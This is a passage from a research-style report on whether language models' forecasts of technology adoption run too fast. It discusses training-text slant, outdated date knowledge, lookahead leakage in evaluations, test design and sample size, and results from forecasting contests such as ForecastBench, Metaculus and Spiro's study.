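They argue that colours are easier because a colour looks much the same across objects. A model that has learned "yellow" from taxis can apply it to bananas, but a picture taken "before a game" looks little like one taken "before an exam". Adoption seems closer to the harder case, since knowing how many people own a microwave says little about how many will own a home robot. For popular products, ownership surveys in the training text may make up for this, so the slant is likely to matter more for new or obscure products, which are also the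 ones people most need forecasts for.

### From word counts to a probability

Language models first learn by predicting the next word, which teaches them what people write and only indirectly what happens. Suppose that a share s of new products succeed and that people write w times as much about each success as about each failure. The odds that a randomly chosen account describes a success are then:

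odds in the text = w × s / (1 − s)

If 10% of products succeed and w is 6, the odds that an account describes a success are 6 × 0.1/0.9, or 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance. The value of six is only an illustration, and is roughly what the race counts would give if every race had one winner and one loser. A model that gave each new product a 40% chance would have a signed error of +0.30. If it had learned to correct for most of the imbalance and behaved as though w were 2, it would give 18%.

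The imbalance could affect a forecast when the model uses comparable cases. If asked about a new household gadget, it might bring up smartphones and microwaves more readily than products that people have forgotten. Psychologists call this availability bias, and *CogBias* (2026) suggests that models may be prone to it because they give too much weight to whatever is frequent or striking in their training text. Models also can't use failures that nobody wrote about, which adds to the survivorship bias already present in adoption data.

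Models are also worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones than at ruling out impossible ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models released between 2018 and 2023. The models almost always rated "The teacher bought the laptop" as more probable than "The laptop bought the teacher". They less consistently rated "The nanny tutored the boy" above "The boy tutored the nanny". Forecasting adoption requires telling likely events from unlikely ones, because a new product's success is nearly always possible.

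A model may also fail to use a relevant fact it has learned. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models everyday problems containing eye-catching but irrelevant numbers. In the title's example, the car wash is so close that walking seems sensible, but the car has to get there too. The models made more mistakes when problems contained more numbers, but they could often produce the common-sense fact they had missed when the researchers removed the original framing. A model might similarly answer correctly that most new gadgets fail, but not use this fact when a question is full of shipment figures and launch dates.

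Announced launch dates could cause a separate error. In 1999, carmakers announced that hydrogen cars would launch in five years, but after 14 years there were still virtually none. A model could underestimate the usual delay between announcement and launch if its training text contained many articles announcing launch dates and few reporting that the products hadn't arrived. Even a correct launch date would not show how many people bought the product.

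Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on answers that people or other models have scored. This could weaken the slant, for example by rewarding accurate forecasts, or preserve it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, which score answers during this stage. When the question asked for the "best" thing, all ten gave higher scores to more common words. Common words also tend to be more positive, and after the researchers adjusted for that, the effect remained in only two models for the "best" question, but in eight for the "worst" question. Scoring single words is very different from forecasting adoption, but the results suggest that later training won't necessarily remove a bias towards the familiar.

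### When a model thinks it is still last year

A model's training cutoff could instead make its adoption forecasts too low. If its training text ends in 2024 and it treats 2024 as the present, it will miss everyone who has bought a product since. It may then describe a fast-growing technology as rarer than it is.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured where models place the present. They gave each model the words "In [year] there" and checked whether it continued with a past-tense verb such as "was" or with "is" or "will". The first year in which present and future verbs became more likely than past ones was the model's implicit current year. Across 13 models that had not yet had further training, this was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. It fell before the cutoff year in eight models, matched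 it in four and fell after it in one.

Telling a model the date, the obvious remedy, made it state the right year far more reliably than it made its verb tenses match that year. The researchers trained a small open model, OLMo2-1B, to use a date in its instructions, then tested it with 351 different years. It gave the right year 94.6% of the time when asked, but its verb tenses matched only 1.7% of the time. Results for newer models varied widely. Two Qwen models, with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters, always stated the right year, but their verbs matched in 53% and 1% of cases, respectively.

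The study did not test forecasts, so the effect on adoption estimates is unknown. If adoption follows a logistic curve, being two years out of date divides the odds of ownership by e^(2r), where r is the annual growth rate. When the true share is 15%, an outdated model would estimate about 12% for a product growing at r = 0.15, such as the robot vacuum cleaner, and about 2% for one growing at r = 1. Outdated knowledge should therefore matter far more for fast-growing products such as AI tools than for most household goods.

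An outdated sense of the current date could also make some forecasts too high. Suppose someone asks in late 2026 whether a product will reach a tenth of households by the end of 2030. A model that assumes it is still 2024 will allow six years for this instead of four. If sales have stalled since 2024, its forecast won't reflect that either.

Researchers could separate the two mechanisms by asking models about ownership before and after the training cutoff. A slant in the text should produce overestimates for both periods, especially for products that got a lot of launch coverage. Outdated knowledge should produce underestimates only after the cutoff. Those underestimates should be largest for fast-growing products and should shrink when the question includes the latest ownership figure. Supplying that figure is a better check than supplying the date, because the date changed the models' verbs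 so little. The two errors could also cancel out, so forecasts that look unbiased on average might still contain both.

### What changing the text could show

To find out whether launch stories cause overestimates, researchers would have to train models on different mixtures of text and compare their forecasts. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) presents a method that could help, although it tests skills and facts instead of forecasts.

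Target thinning leaves all the text in place but stops the model from learning to predict some of it. In one experiment, researchers trained models on chess games while removing 90% of the training signal for replies to check. These models learned to get out of check later than models trained with the full signal. Removing the signal for the same proportion of randomly chosen moves caused no delay, so the effect came from which moves were affected rather than how many. The researchers also compared models that were equally good at predicting the rest of the data, so that a difference in general ability wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the missing signal.

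A similar experiment on adoption would remove some product announcements from one model's training text and an equal amount of random technology writing from another's. If only the first model's forecasts fell, the announcements would be at least partly responsible for the higher forecasts. Researchers could also give extra weight to writing about repairs, second-hand sales and people giving up on products, to see whether that lowered the forecasts further.

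The effect might be small, because models can learn much the same thing from the text that remains. Marosi and Antal trained some chess models only on games in which no one was ever in check. When those models met their first check, they ranked the move that the player actually made first among the legal replies 65–68% of the time. Fully trained models managed 68–71%. The chess results fit this formula:

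change in log-odds = ln[(f + τ) / (1 + τ)]

Here f is the share of the training signal that the researchers kept, and τ is how much the model learns from the rest of the text, relative to the part they thinned. If the same formula held for adoption, halving the announcements would lower a 40% forecast to 25% when the model learned nothing about the product's chances from the rest of the text (τ = 0). If it learned as much from the rest as from the full set of announcements (τ = 1), the forecast would fall only to 33%. Reviews, advertisements and science fiction could all keep τ high. The formula was less accurate for several of the other skills that Marosi and Antal tested, so these figures are only illustrative.

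Cost is another obstacle. Researchers can afford to train small models many times, but small models may forecast so poorly that a change in their answers would mean little. Marosi and Antal did use models of up to one billion parameters to predict how thinning would affect a seven-billion-parameter model, but they were predicting when it would learn skills that small models can also learn, such as matching a verb to its subject.

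## How to test whether a model's adoption forecasts run too fast

Experiments with training text could explain why a model's adoption forecasts run too fast, but someone first has to show that the forecasts do run too fast. Anyone who can question a model can test this if they choose the questions carefully and the model doesn't already know the answers. No one appears to have run the full test described here on adoption forecasts. The studies of its pitfalls used elections, share prices, interest rates and other events, so they show how such a test can go wrong but not how models forecast adoption.

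### The procedure

1. List the technologies before finding out what happened to them. A researcher could take every household device exhibited at one trade show and pick from them at random. The list should also include older technologies, chosen in the same way from an old survey of what people own.
2. For each technology, fix the share, the population, the date and the source that will settle the question. "Will home robots be common by 2030?" has no definite answer. The wording also has to separate owning a product, having tried it and using it daily.
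3. Ask for a full probability distribution, such as the shares that adoption has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of staying below. When most products fail and a few become very popular, a sensible median for each is near zero, but the average outcome is higher. Signed error should therefore use the mean of the distribution, because sensible medians would look too low.
4. Save the forecasts and wait, or use outcomes that came after the model's training. Ask each question several times in separate conversations and average the answers, because they vary.
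5. Calculate the signed error. It also helps to count how often the outcome fell below the model's median. If that happens 70% of the time instead of 50%, the forecasts run fast, even if one runaway success has pulled the average error back to zero.

To compare the model with people, researchers would give human forecasters the same questions on the same day. The model shouldn't see their answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that many test questions come from public forecasting sites, so a model that matches the human crowd may have copied the crowd's forecasts.

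### Separating fast-adoption bias from yes bias

Most adoption questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. A model that says yes too readily will therefore seem to expect fast adoption. Researchers can separate the two biases by writing half of the questions so that "yes" means rapid change and half so that it means persistence, for both new and old technologies:

| | "Yes" means rapid change | "Yes" means persistence |
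|---|---|---|
| New technology | Will at least 10% of Americans own a home robot in 2030? | Will fewer than 10% of Americans own a home robot in 2030? |
| Old technology | Will fewer than 40% of Americans own an upright vacuum cleaner in 2030? | Will at least 40% of Americans own an upright vacuum cleaner in 2030? |

Let b be the yes bias and s the bias towards rapid change. If b is the same in both wordings, the signed error is b + s when "yes" means change and b − s when "yes" means persistence. Half the sum of the two errors is then b, and half the difference is s.

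In this invented example, a model answers both wordings for 40 new and 40 old technologies:

| | Average probability of "yes" | How often "yes" was right | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, "yes" means change | 0.42 | 0.20 | +0.22 |
| New, "yes" means persistence | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| Old, "yes" means change | 0.43 | 0.30 | +0.13 |
| Old, "yes" means persistence | 0.73 | 0.70 | +0.03 |

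For the new technologies, b is (0.22 − 0.06)/2 = 0.08 and s is (0.22 + 0.06)/2 = 0.14. For the old ones, b is also 0.08 and s is 0.05. Asking only the questions in which "yes" means change would have given an average error of 0.175 across the two groups, nearly twice the actual bias towards change, which is the average of s, 0.095.

The old technologies also help rule out another explanation, that the model overestimates how well every product will do, perhaps because it was trained on so many advertisements. Such a model would overestimate both how many people will own home robots and how many will keep their upright vacuum cleaners, so s would be positive for new technologies and negative for old ones. In the example, s is positive for both, which suggests that the model forecasts too much change.

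Researchers can measure the yes bias without waiting for 2030. Exactly one of the two wordings must turn out to be true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. Here they add up to 1.16, and the yes bias is half of the excess, or 0.08. The model has to answer the two wordings in separate conversations, because otherwise it could choose its second answer to make the probabilities add up to 1.

### When the model already knows what happened

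Asking a model to "forecast" the past, for example by estimating 2020 ownership from the standpoint of 2015, avoids waiting years for results, but a recent model may have memorized the answer. This would usually hide a fast-adoption bias, because memorized answers have errors close to zero. If a model's true bias is 0.14 but it has memorized the outcome for half of the technologies, the test will show a bias of only 0.07.

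Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested for such memories by asking about events that no one could have predicted. They gave Llama-2 70B, an older model from Meta, extracts from 1,000 company earnings calls held in autumn 2019 and asked what risks each company faced in 2020. The prompt told the model to use only information available by the date of the call, but 6.8% of the answers mentioned "COVID-19", a term that did not exist when the calls were held. Without the instruction, 12.2% did. The model also picked the winners of very close elections to the US House of Representatives 70–80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

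Hiding names doesn't reliably stop a model from recognising the subject. When Sarkar and Vafa removed the company's name from an extract, GPT-4 still identified the company 70% of the time. A model could likewise recognise a product described only as "a voice-controlled speaker launched at $199".

A more direct way to check a model is to test whether it has memorized past outcomes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price that day went "up", "down" or was "unknown". They called the combined probability of "up" and "down" the model's Lookahead Propensity. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when news of a government loan sent the shares up by about 318%, the model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%. Average propensity fell almost to zero for dates after the model's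 training data ended in December 2023.

They then checked whether the model's forecasts from news headlines were better when its propensity was high. A one-step rise in the model's rating of a headline predicted a 0.21% higher return the next day. When the propensity was one standard deviation higher, this effect was 0.067 percentage points larger, an increase of about a third. The extra accuracy was no longer detectable after the training cutoff, as we would expect if it came from memory.

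An adoption test could ask whether a quarter of households owned a smart speaker in 2020, with "unknown" as an option, and separately report results for technologies whose adoption the model seems to remember. However, a model can answer confidently without remembering the fact. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked about economic growth at that time. Some models had no training text from after that date, so they couldn't have known the answer. In the best case, these models ranked a randomly chosen "yes" case above a "no" case 64% of the time, because they had general expectations about dates and eras. Researchers should therefore compare a model's apparent memory with the performance of models that couldn't have seen the answer, instead of with the 50% expected from guessing.

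### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Of the questions, 201 were resolved before every model's training cutoff and 276 after. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in their Brier scores.

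The later questions weren't much harder. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. On questions settled in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to January 2025, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models were trained on so much text about elections and wars. Models may be able to suppress adoption figures for an obscure gadget as easily as business statistics, but the iPhone's success is probably as hard to suppress as an election result.

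Reading a model's reasoning won't reveal the problem either. Almost 99% of the written explanations from models trained to reason at length mentioned no later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067).

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) may help explain why such instructions fail. They worked for 82.5% of direct facts, such as who was president, but for only 19.2% of questions about the indirect effects of later events. For example, a model told that it is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but may say 2021 because it knows about the pandemic. Adoption questions are often indirect in the same way. To forecast the use of video calls in 2021 as if it were 2018, a model would have to ignore the pandemic even though the prompt doesn't mention it.

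In that study, reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70–72%, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* counted how often a model switched to the answer that fitted the earlier date, while Li and colleagues measured how accurate its probabilities were. A model could switch its answer and still give suspiciously accurate probabilities. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that recall-based prompts improved results further, especially on indirect questions, but better results don't prove that the model has forgotten what happened after the earlier date.

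### Changing the date on the question

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, checked whether models obeyed such an instruction by changing the date in the prompt and nothing else of substance. They gave each model real figures for American interest rates, inflation and economic growth and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version gave the true date, such as May 2005, and the other dated the same figures February 2030. In both versions, they told the model to use no knowledge from later than three years before the true date. A model that obeyed should give the same range of forecasts for both dates.

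The researchers tested three open models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) on 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and collected 100 answers to each version. All three models failed on all three economic measures. Their forecasts differed most between versions around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. For example, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates when the November 2008 figures had their true date than when they were dated 2030, usually because the models took the correctly dated figures as the start of a recession.

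A second test moved the cutoff up to the true date, so that the models could use what people knew at the time. All three models failed this test too. At least some of the failure came from looking ahead. When forecasting inflation from August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Background knowledge may also have contributed. A model has a lot of it about 2008 but very little about the months after its training, so its accuracy on past dates may overstate how well it forecasts the future, even if it never looks ahead.

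A model might also react to the date for reasons other than memory of what happened. Eliseev and Seleznev found that forecasts mostly varied less between different future dates than between real and fake dates. Other reasons would be harder to rule out for adoption, because newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention. A sensible forecaster might therefore expect a gadget owned by 4% of households to spread faster in 2030 than in 1990. It would be better evidence of memory if the true date raised forecasts for products that later succeeded and lowered them for products that failed.

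Letting the model search the web can again expose it to later information, even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that filtered Google searches returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of questions, and revealed the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A model using pages with leaks had a Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.24 when it used pages without leaks.

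The safest test uses outcomes from after the model's release. Paleka and colleagues warn that the training cutoffs developers publish are only approximate, and suggest that researchers who rely on them leave a gap of a few months.

### Who chose the questions

Unrepresentative questions can make a test misleading even if the model has no memory of the outcomes. Some researchers generate questions from news articles after the event. Paleka and colleagues note that a company gets less coverage after it shuts down, so this method rarely produces a question about its later revenue, even though forecasters could easily have asked one beforehand. Discontinued gadgets would disappear from the test in the same way, so it would miss the cases where a forecaster that overestimates adoption speed makes its largest errors.

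Questions written in advance have a different problem, because people write them about technologies in the news, such as humanoid robots. Heavy launch coverage might make a model overestimate adoption, so a bias measured on those products could be larger than the bias for ordinary ones. Picking products at random from a complete list avoids both problems.

A question's deadline can also reveal its answer. If a researcher in 2026 collects only questions that already have answers, and one is whether half of households will own a product by 2035, the answer must be yes, because no one could know yet that it was no. Paleka and colleagues found that events had settled at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset before their deadlines, and that at least 10% of another dataset was trivial to answer for a similar reason. They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer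 could be known by the time of the test.

### Why a list of successes makes forecasts look slow

If a dataset contains only events that happened, its signed error (the average forecast probability minus the share of events that happened) can never show that forecasts run too fast, because no probability can exceed 1. Suppose that 40 out of 100 new products reach 10% of households by their deadlines, and that a well-calibrated forecaster who can't tell them apart gives each a 40% chance. The signed error is zero over all 100 products, but 0.40 − 1 = −0.60 over the 40 successes, so the forecaster seems far too cautious. A forecaster who gave every product a 70% chance would have a signed error of +0.30 over all 100, but −0.30 over the successes.

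Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Imagine nine products that reach 10% of households, one per year from 2021 to 2029. A forecaster who knows this schedule, but not which product comes when, forecasts the average date, 2025, for each. At the end of 2025, a dataset of products that have reached 10% will contain only the first five, whose average date is 2023. The forecasts for those five will look two years too late on average, although the forecasts for all nine are right on average. Products that never reach 10% make this worse, because a sensible forecaster allows for that possibility and the dataset leaves them out. The CUSP benchmark, covered in a later section, has this kind of selection.

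Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that a score that normally rewards honest probabilities stops doing so when the evaluator selects cases by their outcome. If only successes count, a forecaster scores best by saying 100% every time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop where people check the forecast only when strawberries sell out by midday, which gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate. Researchers can still check calibration by grouping cases by forecast, as long as they include the failures.

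### How many technologies the test needs

A test with few questions can easily miss a real bias. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the individual errors divided by the square root of the number of questions. For yes-or-no questions, 0.45 is a realistic standard deviation. It is roughly what a forecaster would get by giving every product the same probability when 28% of them succeed. With 24 questions, the standard error is

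0.45 / √24 ≈ 0.09

so a measured bias of 0.10 would be barely larger than its standard error. If the true bias were 0.10, a test of this size would detect it only about one time in five.

The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% significance level. The number of questions required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.45² / 0.10² ≈ 160

where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Halving the bias to 0.05 would quadruple the number to about 640. In the invented example, the 40 new technologies give a standard error of about 0.07, so their bias of 0.14 is only just distinguishable from zero, and the bias of 0.05 for old technologies isn't. Showing that the bias differs by 0.10 between new and old technologies would take about 320 of each.

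These numbers count independent outcomes. Asking about one product in two wordings measures the yes bias better but still gives only one outcome. Asking about the same product in four years doesn't give four independent outcomes either. If the errors within each group of four have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size falls by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so 160 questions are worth about 84 independent ones. A recession could also slow sales of every gadget on the list at once, so it is worth repeating the test in another period.

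Arunkumar and colleagues had the same difficulty with economic data. Most of the modern models they tested had memorized which years had strong growth, but if this improved the models' real-time estimates of American GDP, the effect was too small to detect with the available observations.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers could test many forecasts without waiting for the outcomes by using a model trained only on text that predates them. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931, was the largest such model its makers knew of in April 2026. Researchers could ask it to forecast how many American homes would have a refrigerator or a television in 1950, and which 1920s inventions would fail.

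No published study appears to have asked such a model for adoption shares. The nearest result is in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), which measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows that later events were harder for the model to predict, but not whether it predicts change too soon.

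The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model, talkie, described a 2026 in which railways cross Europe and steamships take ten days to travel between London and New York. Ocean liners were faster than that in 1930, so the model may have drawn on much older books. A single chatbot answer is very weak evidence, but it suggests that old text could make forecasts too slow.

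Some text from after the cutoff slipped into talkie's training data, so it can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. The chat version was also trained on ratings and conversation from Claude, a modern model, so the version without that training would be safer for a test. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 2,344 events for measuring how much a model has learned and whether its knowledge stops at the cutoff.

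The form of the question also matters. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained only on historical text did best at representing the past when tested on the probabilities they assigned to ready-made answers, but did much worse than commercial models at writing their own. An adoption test could therefore measure the probability a model assigns to "one home in ten has a refrigerator", "two homes in ten" and so on, which would also produce the full distribution that the procedure needs.

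A bias in talkie would be weak evidence of one in models trained on the modern web, because newspapers and patents from the 1920s may slant towards new technology more or less than websites do. Models with recent cutoffs would be more relevant. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series with yearly cutoffs and reports that one version, whose data ended in 2020, got steadily worse at predicting text from later years. Eliseev and Seleznev caution that models of this type are far smaller than today's leading ones, so they may forecast badly for reasons unrelated to bias. But researchers could ask an early and a late version from one series the same adoption questions. The difference between their signed errors would show roughly how much bias hindsight was hiding in the later version.

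## What forecasting contests and market questions show

Language models have answered thousands of forecasting questions, in contests against people and in studies that use questions from betting markets. Most concern politics, the economy, sport or company news over the next few months. The results show how well models forecast in general, and one study shows the direction of their errors on technology questions, but no contest or study measures adoption forecasts separately.

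### Level with the best people, or nearly

ForecastBench is an ongoing contest between AI systems and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It includes "dataset questions" from published figures such as share prices and interest rates, and "market questions" from platforms such as Metaculus and the betting site Polymarket. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

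Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so AI systems that keep improving are measured against an old human score. The institute adjusts that score statistically and admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that they do better in teams.

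Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price they were given, so the problem isn't unique to AI. It matters for adoption forecasts because questions such as what share of households will own a new gadget in five years usually have no market price to copy.

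Metaculus compares bots (AI forecasting programs) with people more directly. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

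The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals still led in the summer by 0.26 points per question, which is far too small a lead to distinguish from a tie. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

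Some sceptics have changed their minds. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, now judges that AI forecasters are close to the best people. (He works with Preseen, a company that makes one.)

These results make it hard to argue that the best AI systems generally forecast worse than good human forecasters. They apply less to ordinary chatbots, because the top bots search the news, query several models and combine the answers. In the spring contest, the best of the simpler bots that Metaculus ran itself came 18th out of 173. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

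### Why a good score can hide a bias

A bot can match professional forecasters and still overestimate adoption, because its Metaculus score measures its accuracy relative to theirs. If the bot and the professionals overestimated a product's sales equally, the score would be zero.

An average over many topics can also hide a large error in one of them. Suppose a forecaster is unbiased except on adoption, where every probability is 0.25 too high. This adds 0.25², or about 0.06, to the Brier score on adoption questions. If those questions make up 5% of the contest, the overall Brier score rises by only about 0.003, which is too small a difference to make one forecaster look better than another.

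Contest questions also have short deadlines. All the questions in the spring 2026 contest had answers by May. One that Metaculus calls typical asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first three months of the year. Deliveries are fairly close to a measure of adoption, since they add to the number of owners, but a forecaster can get a good estimate by starting from the previous quarter's figure. Errors in the growth rate have little time to build up, so they would barely affect scores in a contest made up of quarterly questions. While adoption is low, a forecaster who sets the annual growth rate r too high by 0.1 will overestimate adoption by about 2.5% after three months and 65% after five years.

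Metaculus's standard prompt gives the bots guidance that ordinary users may not think to include. It instructs the model to state the outcome if nothing changed, and adds that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for the contest, where 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved as no, but it is also close to an instruction to avoid fast-adoption bias. Without that guidance, the same model might give a higher probability if a user simply asked whether home robots would be common by 2031.

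### Overestimates on technology questions

One study reports the direction of models' errors on technology. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model received a question with its background description and gave a single probability. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

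All three models overestimated the probability of "yes" on average. Their average signed errors were +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini. They were also much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, with Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.084 for the crowd.

Spiro then sorted some of the questions by topic and compared the models' average signed error with the crowd's. "Before ChatGPT" below means that the question resolved before November 2022:

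| Topic | Questions | Models | People, before ChatGPT | People, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 31 | +0.079 | +0.001 | +0.017 |
| Geopolitics | 109 | +0.074 | +0.068 | −0.065 |
| Health | 40 | +0.121 | −0.016 | +0.168 |
| Society | 46 | +0.167 | +0.133 | +0.027 |
| Technology | 24 | +0.249 | +0.250 | −0.081 |

The models overestimated the probability of technology events the most. If 30% of those events happened, for example, the models would have given them an average probability of about 55%.

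Some of this error is the general yes bias. The models' average error across the other four topics was about +0.10, which leaves roughly 0.15 that might be specific to technology. But Spiro did not ask each question in both a "change" and a "persistence" wording, so the remaining 0.15 could also be yes bias, if that bias is stronger when a model knows little about the subject.

The sample is also small. With 24 questions, the standard error is about 0.09, as in the previous section's example, so an error of +0.249 is probably a real overestimate. But the gap of 0.15 between technology and the other topics has a standard error of about 0.10 and could easily be chance. Technology also stands out only because its error was the highest of five topics, and one topic would probably have ranked highest by chance even if there were no real difference between them.

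The models were asked about events that had already happened, which could have skewed the result in either direction. Spiro flagged 27% of the 568 questions as probably memorized because all three models were correct and extremely confident. Memorization may have hidden part of the models' bias on technology, which could be larger than +0.249. But the prompt gave the models no news and no date to forecast from. Unlike the people on Metaculus, they couldn't see when a deadline was approaching and nothing had happened, so some of their overestimate may come from missing information.

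Before ChatGPT, people overestimated the technology events by almost exactly as much as the models. Their errors also followed a similar pattern across all five topics, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training text, which would support the idea that a slant in writing about technology reaches the forecasts. A simpler explanation is that people and models were answering questions about the same events. If an unusual number of those events failed to happen, both would have overestimated them, even if neither had learned from the other. The correlation is also based on only five topics and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

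The study's main result has a similar weakness. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro takes as a sign that the three behave almost like a single forecaster. But each error is a probability minus an outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters chose their probabilities independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 35% of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.78. The 0.77 correlation therefore doesn't show how much the models have in common. The fact that all three leaned towards yes is better evidence of a shared fault, which averaging their answers would not remove.

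After ChatGPT's launch, the human error on technology changed to −0.081, meaning that people slightly underestimated how often the events would happen. Spiro suggests that Metaculus users, many of whom know a lot about technology, may have learned to correct for overconfidence. However, this figure comes from only eight questions, and if one of the events that happened had not, the error would have been +0.044. The difference between the two periods is too sensitive to single outcomes to show that people improved or are now better than models.

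Spiro's result is still the closest to a direct measurement in this section, and it suggests that models overestimate how fast technologies are adopted. The evidence is weak because the models are old and the study doesn't separate questions about how many people will use something from other technology questions. A model could predict rocket launches too early and still forecast robot ownership sensibly.

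### Accuracy without a direction

A larger and more recent study gives a more favourable picture of how models handle technology. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket. The models saw only the question, with no background or news. These are their Brier scores for questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards:

| Model | Science and technology | All topics |
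|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.159 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.178 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.179 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.274 | 0.234 |

Among topics with at least 20 questions, three of the four Claude models did worst on sports and the fourth did worst on geopolitics. Only the smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, did worst on science and technology, where it would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

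Some of the Claude models may have seen the answers in training. The researchers treated questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 as new to every model, but Sonnet 4.6's training data ran until January 2026. Opus 4.1, which did best on science and technology, is the safest of the four to judge by because its training data ended in about March 2025.

These scores don't contradict Spiro's result. A Brier score equals the square of the average signed error plus the variance of the individual errors, so Opus 4.6's score of 0.170 is compatible with any average signed error between −0.41 and +0.41, including Spiro's +0.249 on technology.

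A low score can also mean that the questions were easy. If only 20% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who says 20% every time scores 0.16, slightly worse than Opus 4.1 and better than the other models. Across all topics, always giving the overall share of events that happened would score about 0.216. The study doesn't report that share for science and technology alone, so it is unclear whether the models forecast those questions more skillfully or the outcomes just fell more heavily on one side. The researchers could calculate signed errors for the 95 science and technology questions from the probabilities and outcomes they already have.

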